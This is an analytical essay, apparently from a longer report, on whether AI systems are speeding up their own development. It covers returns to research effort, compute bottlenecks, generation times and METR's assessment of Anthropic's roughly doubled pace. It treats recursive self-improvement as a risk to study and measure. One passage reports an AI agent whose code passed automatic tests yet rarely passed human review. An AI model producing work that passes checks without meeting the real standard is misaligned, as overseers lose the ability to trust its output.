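Forecasters can estimate how good language models will be in two years by extrapolating from past progress, though doing so is risky. They have no comparable trend for a rival approach. V-JEPA 2's success rate with robot arms is a single measurement on one kind of task, and no known trend connects it to the ability to do research. Many of the companies involved also disclose very little. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35% had a commercial offering, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

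Developers also can't estimate how much computation an undiscovered algorithm will need, as they can for a larger language model. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system might run on hardware no more powerful than a good gaming computer, in which case almost anyone could build it once they knew how. If it needs more computation than today's largest models, a correct idea might go unused for years. For example, researchers had the basic method for training neural networks in the 1980s, but it didn't transform image recognition until 2012, when they had faster chips and far more data.

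People also tend to recognise a breakthrough only afterwards. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, as a better way to translate between languages. Few readers could have known it would matter more than the many other designs published that year. If today's AI does lack an essential idea, that idea may already have been published.

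With no trend to extend, forecasters fall back on a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events whose frequency they can count. The following example is only an illustration. Suppose that paradigm-level advances in AI happen at random but at a steady average rate. If there were k of them in the past twelve years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

1 − e^(−kt/12)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

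| Advances counted in the past twelve years | Another within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 57% |
| 2 | 28% | 57% | 81% |
| 3 | 39% | 71% | 92% |

The formula's estimate of the chance of another advance within five years depends on which past developments count as advances. Someone who counts three (the transformer, the training of huge general-purpose models around 2020 and the use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning in 2024) gets 71%. Someone who regards the later two as ways of using transformers counts only one and gets 34%.

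The choice of period matters almost as much. If it begins two years earlier, it includes the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012. A strict count then gives two advances in fourteen years instead of one in twelve, and the five-year chance rises from 34% to 51%. New cases will be just as hard to classify. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI's first product could be a language model. If it is, and it generalises much better than its rivals, people will disagree about whether it belongs to the old paradigm or a new one.

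The table also gives the chance of any paradigm-level advance, which may not be the one that research needs. If only half of such advances would supply the missing ability, the five-year chances fall to 46% and 19%. If instead LeCun and Sutton are both right, and AI needs two separate advances, the chances fall to 36% and 7%. However, far more people are now looking for new approaches, with far more money, than at any time in the past twelve years. That should raise the rate of advances unless ideas have become harder to find to the same degree.

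The critics' own dates are vague. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and might take much longer. In the 2025 interview, Sutskever gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person. This uncertainty isn't a reason to expect a long wait, because a forecaster this unsure can't rule out a date as early as 2027 or as late as 2045.

### Could today's AI find its own successor?

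If current models can do AI research, they could look for the next paradigm themselves, and their limits would matter only until they found it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* bases a version of this reply on Sutton's own essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which he observed that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. If that was true of chess and image recognition, it may be true of inventing AI. The post cites an MIT study suggesting that AI could work directly on neural networks' weights, instead of writing code as human researchers do.

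Sarma and colleagues describe the counter-reply that current designs may lack both the abilities that full automation requires and the ability to invent a design that has them. If inventing a new kind of AI takes the sort of conceptual leap that models can't reliably make, then relying on them to invent it assumes the ability in dispute. Good's original argument avoided this problem because an ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, already better than people at designing machines. Today's models surpass people at some activities, but nobody knows whether inventing a new kind of AI is one of them.

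The counter-reply is a good reason not to take the discovery for granted, but it doesn't show that the discovery is impossible. Models have found proofs that eluded mathematicians for more than a century, so they can produce at least some original ideas. In AI research, as in mathematics, a computer can also test many proposals. An AI could try thousands of changes to a learning algorithm on small networks and keep whatever works. This would help least with an idea whose advantage appears only in very large networks, where each test might cost millions of dollars, or with one that improves an ability nobody knows how to measure. The AI agents that Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested had trouble with this kind of open-ended work, though the agents had only six days.

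AI also doesn't have to invent a new paradigm alone. LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes have already supplied ideas, and much of the remaining work is engineering: finding a version that doesn't collapse or forget, then making it work at a larger scale. Current models are good at engineering, so they could bring a new paradigm forward by years without contributing any deep ideas, as long as one of these critics is right about what is missing.

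## When AI that improves AI would accelerate itself

Because ideas get harder to find, a loop in which AI designs better AI would speed up only if each improvement adds more research than the next one requires. I. J. Good thought such a loop was bound to end in an explosion, but many technologies help to improve themselves without explosive progress. For example, engineers design computer chips on computers, and chip density has still grown at a fairly steady rate for decades.

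If it does, AI progress accelerates even if outside inputs such as staff and computing hardware don't grow. This is called self-sustaining acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if the acceleration sustained itself, but even a self-sustaining acceleration could be too weak or too brief to count as one.

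### From better AI to more research

Suppose AI can do all of AI research and a company's stock of chips stays the same. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the two gives a workforce of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

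Suppose these researchers find a way to run the same AI on half the computation. The same chips can then run 40 million of them instead of 20 million. The next halving is harder to find, and some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. If 40 million researchers take as long to find the next halving as 20 million took to find the last one, progress continues at the same pace. If they take less time, progress speeds up, and if they take more, it slows down.

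The Jones equation for the growth of ideas can express this:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work an AI gets out of a given amount of computation. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers R is proportional to A. Replacing R with a multiple of A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Multiplying both sides by A gives the amount by which efficiency rises per year:

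dA/dt = c × A^m, where m = 1 + λ − β

The feedback exponent m combines two opposing effects. Higher efficiency means more researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, but also that the easier ideas are gone, which lowers it through β. If λ is larger, m is above 1 and the growth rate rises. If the two are equal, m is 1 and growth is exponential. If β is larger, m is below 1 and the growth rate falls towards zero, although AI keeps improving.

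Most researchers express the same threshold as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, because m is then above 1 too, but how quickly it speeds up depends on m. If r is 1.5 and β is 1, then m is 1.5, and the growth rate doubles with every two doublings of efficiency. If r is 1.5 and β is 0.1, m is only 1.05, and it takes 20 doublings of efficiency to double the growth rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead uses r for the exponent called m here.

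As an example, suppose efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research. The table shows how the growth rate then changes:

| Feedback exponent m | Growth rate after 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75% of the initial rate | 67% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.2 times the initial rate | 5.7 times | No value |

If m is 1.5, the pace reaches ten times its initial level after about 1.6 years, and the equation goes to infinity at about 1.8 years, so it gives no value for the two-year mark. If m is 0.7, the pace slows, but efficiency still improves more than fivefold in two years, compared with ninefold if it had kept tripling every year.

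Past research in other fields doesn't show which case applies in general. If λ is 1, Jones's β of 3 for the whole US economy gives an r of one third, and the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips gives an r of 5. Researchers therefore have to estimate r for AI software itself. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips can take years to manufacture and install.

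### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI. They measured research output using existing estimates of how fast software had improved in language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, and measured research input by counting the papers published in each field every year. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold.

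Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so it includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that speeds up sharply. The table gives their results for the other two fields, along with a newer estimate from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That paper mainly measures how fast the cost of running a model falls, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

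| Estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models use ideas that came from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending on computing and its number of staff since late 2022. They don't give a single figure for r, but their inputs imply about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method also leaves out relevant work, in this case academic research that OpenAI used. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at OpenAI, so counting it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

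The separate estimates of λ and β look less believable than their ratio. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. But because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, progress should be less than ten times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

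This matters for predictions of speed, because people who agree on r can still disagree about the timing by more than a year and a half. Chan and colleagues use the two averages to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster about 17 months after full automation, if nothing else got in the way. With λ lowered to 1 and r unchanged, it would take about 23 months. They also assume that efficiency starts by doubling every 4.5 months. If it starts by tripling each year instead, the 17 months become about 29. With both changes, reaching the tenfold pace takes more than three years.

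All these estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing very fast. Some software improvements pay off only at large scale. The transformer, for instance, helps large training runs far more than small ones. If AI systems doing research had a fixed stock of chips, they might get less from each new idea than people did in the past, and the true r would be lower than estimated. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as reinforcement learning and better use of tools.

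### Whether thinking can replace experiments

So far the equation has treated researchers as the only input, but AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending at a leading AI company. If thinking and computing power multiply together, as thinking and laboratory work do in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, only the remaining third of the exponent applies to the thinking that extra AI researchers add, which divides r by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the others fall below 1 too.

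Whether AI can accelerate itself on fixed hardware therefore depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily the two inputs can replace each other, the more the companies should have increased their computation per employee in response.

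In fact, companies increased computation per employee so much that σ is estimated at 2.58. A value above 1 means the inputs are good substitutes. If this is right, a large number of AI researchers could make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that a company needs a certain number of experiments close to the size of its largest models, rather than a certain amount of computation. Those models kept growing, so each full-sized experiment became more expensive even though each unit of computation became cheaper. The cost of an experiment rose faster than pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if experiments were indispensable. With this change, they estimate σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate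 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace a missing experiment.

The two results lead to very different conditions for self-sustaining acceleration once AI can do all the thinking:

| σ | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by thinking's share of research input above 1 |
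| Below 1 | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training its models, a ratio based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant in their data, which is a serious problem for the version that depends on that number. The other version is unreliable too, because its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computation differently.

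Other evidence is also mixed. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and test. That favours the pessimistic version. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at such predictions. Companies could also shift towards ideas that take little computation to test, though they have had little reason to look for them while their computing power was growing several-fold a year.

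A shortage of chips could stop the acceleration from sustaining itself but still allow a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post, considers a case in which computation limits progress only mildly, with θ at −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83). Unlimited AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. The pace would fall as ideas got harder to find, but a company might make many years' worth of progress first. If research labour and computation instead combined as in a harmonic average, unlimited researchers would only double the pace.

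### Data, human tasks and training time

Data could also run short, since developers are using up the public supply of human-written text. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit when a computer can check the answers. Chan and colleagues note that much of AI research can be checked this way, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the result improved. The loop could therefore continue in AI research even if a shortage of data limited AI's other abilities.

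The derivation of m assumes that AI does all of the research. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an explosion is possible before AI does all of it, if automation advances quickly enough, but they say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult. Tadepalli tries to avoid this problem by separating growth in the share of research tasks that AI can do from growth in the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks.

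In Tadepalli's model, AI accelerates its own improvement only if its efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace. If AI only learns to do more tasks, a company has to spread the same computation over all of them, and the total amount of AI labour stays fixed.

To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses the 96 tasks on which METR measures time horizons. If AI research is divided between short and long tasks in the same way, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks automated, far above the threshold of 1, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varies the inputs over the range of published evidence, both returns are above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not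 the probability of an explosion. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of simulations, so better measurements of it would reduce the uncertainty most.

The returns for tasks are probably too high, because Tadepalli's model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. For example, a researcher may take ten minutes to decide which of two surprising results to trust, but an AI that can program for a week might still be bad at it. Tadepalli also leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, so the 49% does not account for the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied.

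Even if AI could do every task, it would have to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less computation. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either approach can shorten the wait.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

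The earlier example shows why waiting matters. With m at 1.5, efficiency in the equation reaches a million times its initial level about 16 hours before becoming infinite. All further progress would have to happen in those 16 hours, which is too short to train one large model.

Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects progress to become infinite. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, after AI takes over the research, efficiency can rise by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion before reaching its limits. Ord argues that the curve will probably change shape well before any such limit because of the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI to the better AI it helps to build.

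Growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite at every date. One of Ord's examples is the equation dA/dt = A × log(A), in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of efficiency. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. The result is doubly exponential growth, which eventually overtakes any exponential but never becomes infinite. Few equations that treat progress as continuous behave this way, but it is the normal case when improvements arrive in separate steps.

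Suppose a new AI arrives every three months. The first improves efficiency by 32%, which would triple it in a year if each later AI did the same. Instead, the percentage gain rises with the square root of efficiency, as it does when m is 1.5. The eighth AI improves efficiency by about 150%, and after two years efficiency is about 57 times its initial level. That is far more than the ninefold gain from steady tripling, but the continuous equation had already reached infinity by then. With a fixed generation time, efficiency stays finite because only a limited number of improvements, each finite, can happen by any given date.

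Ord proves that a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve becomes infinite, requires that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and that their total gains grow without limit. If the first generation takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. But if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no asymptote even though the generation time shrinks towards zero. When the generations shrink fast enough, improving AI by the same fixed amount each time is enough to reach infinity.

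Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can shorten generations without limit. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but it improves only a small part of the system. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, another 2026 paper, also includes in its equations the delay between an improvement and its effect on research.

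If generations stop getting shorter and each brings the same percentage gain, growth settles at a new exponential rate. Ord therefore expects AI progress to start at the speed of human research, accelerate while AI shortens the generations, continue for a time at a constant rate set by machines, and finally level off. That constant rate could be extremely high. If each generation is 50% better than the last, shortening the generation time from six months to one month raises yearly growth from 2.25-fold to 130-fold. An intelligence explosion could therefore still pack years of progress into months, even without an asymptote.

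Ord also warns against reading too much into rising measurements. If an AI's ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, growth is faster than exponential, but it doesn't have to lead to an asymptote. Even an infinite METR time horizon would show only that an AI no longer fails at the kind of task METR tests. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would better indicate what to expect.

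### Testing the loop on today's AI

The conditions based on r all assume full automation, which has not happened. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition that also applies while people still do part of the work. They multiply together the strengths of three steps in the loop: how much research effort improves efficiency, how much efficiency raises the ability of AI models, and how much the improved models add to research effort. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

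For the first step, they assume an r of 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. To keep up the pace, that seven-point gain must then triple research effort. With continuous compounding, each point must make AI research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

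Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. To reach the threshold, the gain would have had to be about twelvefold.

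Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor if experiments still need chips. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the last eight of the 16 points had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, it would be only about 8%, so even the 9% average would mean the loop was already sustaining itself. The calculation is a reason to doubt that AI had reached self-sustaining acceleration by mid-2026, but it doesn't justify much confidence that it was far away. Measurements of how fast models are improving inside AI companies are a more direct test.

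The condition also leaves out money. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could produce acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. The second loop is slower because data centres take time to build, and it falls outside the usual definition of self-sustaining acceleration because it relies on a growing stock of hardware.

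Even where the condition holds, it may not hold for long. If AI researchers know how to improve only some of the processes involved in running an AI, the others will eventually limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration before that happens a growth spurt. They also describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but in the one run that METR analysed, progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than when people did the work.

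Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow abilities have to improve for the loop to continue. AI could improve rapidly at writing efficient code, and perhaps at mathematics, where computers can check the answers, without improving much at running a company or judging an ambiguous medical result. Faster progress in AI research would then bring only a small part of the scientific speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. But narrow abilities could also lead to broad ones if a system searching for better algorithms found one that lets models learn efficiently while they work, an ability that several critics think today's AI lacks.

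## Whether AI development is already speeding up

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's internal data. Researchers from the evaluation organisation METR examined it between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear specification.

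The doubling is far below the tenfold rise that would count as a steep acceleration, and it concerns AI models, not science. But if AI caused it, AI is already speeding up AI development.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff members. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and figures on training computation, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

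The main measurement that METR could publish uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the result depends partly on three models that finished training between July and October 2026 and that nobody outside Anthropic can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new and larger class of model, and otherwise kept the same pace. Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had risen as newer models entered the data,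 from 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index result: it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3, and its team members disagreed. METR explains that a marked acceleration would normally be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Most people on the project came to believe in a doubling after seeing the internal evidence.

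Readers cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public and removed it. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

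Anthropic has mixed incentives. A company about to sell shares benefits from reports of rapid progress, but Anthropic's safety policy also requires costly precautions if AI doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future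 models.

### Other ways to read the index

METR gives two reasons why the index might exaggerate the speed-up. The index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic started behind and was catching up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' and their scores understate their ability. Anthropic's models now lead the field, so catching up can explain a fast year but not many more.

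In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a more specific explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The post argued that OpenAI's and Anthropic's index scores each sped up once, by a factor of about two, when the company began training models at large scale to reason before answering. OpenAI did this first, and as a result the index score of the best available model also began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024, but they did by a similar amount a year later.

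This explains the size of the change very well, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since. Reinforcement learning's share of training computation can't keep growing forever. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should slow once that share stops growing, unless the company finds another method.

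Rodriguez describes a third reading, from Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. If that jump is counted separately, the rest of the curve shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026) replotted the published scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits them well. METR is confident that training computation did not start to grow faster, but that may not rule out a jump, since a company can stay on the same long-run trend by taking one big step after several small ones.

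| Reading of Anthropic's scores since late 2025 | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Ord, with a one-off jump at Mythos | about 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a jump and a steeper slope | 1.63 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

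The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the index was only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic did not redact, and was never the main reason for its conclusion. That is true, but it can only persuade people who already trust METR. A better reply is that all these readings show some acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tested the claim on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced. Anthropic's models are very probably improving faster than they used to, but public evidence supports a factor of 1.4 about as well as a factor of 2.

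### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times, AI would be adding about a third of a year's progress, at the old pace, each year.

Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is hidden. The visible part is based partly on timing, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. Anthropic's researchers don't all agree. Of the eleven whom METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that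 cause.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI would have to help researchers enormously to double the pace of a whole company. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI models improve because companies use more computation and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2). Cotra puts the required speedup in methods at two to three times.

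Finding better methods takes thinking and experiments. If progress depends on the geometric average of the two, a twofold to threefold gain in methods requires four to nine times as much thinking when the amount of experimentation stays the same. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

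Cotra finds it striking that the staff's own estimates are similar, at about twelvefold. But by the same calculation, anyone who doubts that AI has made researchers ten times as productive has reason to doubt that it has doubled the pace. The calculation also assumes that thinking and experiments multiply together. If thinking can replace experiments more easily than that, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle, a smaller productivity gain would be enough to double the pace.

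METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or computation for training or experiments would stop further progress over the next twelve months. Because METR had access to internal records, this is better evidence than the yearly public figures that Whitfill and Wu had to use. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in its conclusion. Even without a bottleneck, a doubled pace does not show that Anthropic has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because the company's computing power was also growing.

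Cost could also become a limit. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that its heaviest users among researchers each consumed about $7,500 of AI output a day by mid-August, double the figure five weeks earlier. Four more doublings would bring that to $120,000 a day at list prices. OpenAI probably pays far less than that to run the models, perhaps a tenth, but this delays the problem by only three or four doublings.

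### What other companies report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

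AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code during this time, as it did at Anthropic. So we can't tell from the share of code AI writes alone whether research is going faster. About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Things may have changed since October, or he may have meant any use of AI in building AI, including help with ordinary programming. Both companies may also be right about themselves, since METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and staff at the two companies may use AI very differently.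 The October report is the better evidence because it included measurements.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal data also show less dramatic progress than benchmarks do. Naam compares the length of real internal tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with the length predicted from METR's time horizons. The actual length grew far more slowly than the predicted length between June and October 2026. Naam largely leaves out Anthropic, which has not released similarly detailed data.

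Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The increase is probably real, since METR also heard of early signs of AI contributing independently to several parts of the training process. But the research work that a company hands over first is likely to be the easiest, and most of the speed-up so far has come from AI assisting people.

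### Why faster work is hard to measure

The best-known warning about such figures comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

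The trial used models from early 2025, so the 19% figure is no guide to the effect of AI tools in 2026. People's misjudgment of their own speed matters more, because it may persist with better tools. Benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. A METR progress report describes giving some of the trial's tasks to an AI agent. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

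METR had trouble getting a representative sample for a second trial because AI had become so popular. To measure the effect of AI, METR needs programmers to submit tasks before they know whether they will be allowed to use it. By February 2026, 30% to 50% of the participants told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The programmers who expected the most from AI were not taking part. Because the trial lacked the people and tasks that probably gain most, METR regards its new estimate as a likely lower bound and has redesigned the experiment. The refusals show how useful programmers believe AI is, but the first trial is a reason not to treat that belief as a measure of AI's actual effect.

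Surveys avoid the problem of the missing tasks but depend entirely on such beliefs. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR saw reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Users of its most capable internal model estimated an average gain of about twelvefold, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster work by individuals does not necessarily speed up the company as much. In a May 2026 review, METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

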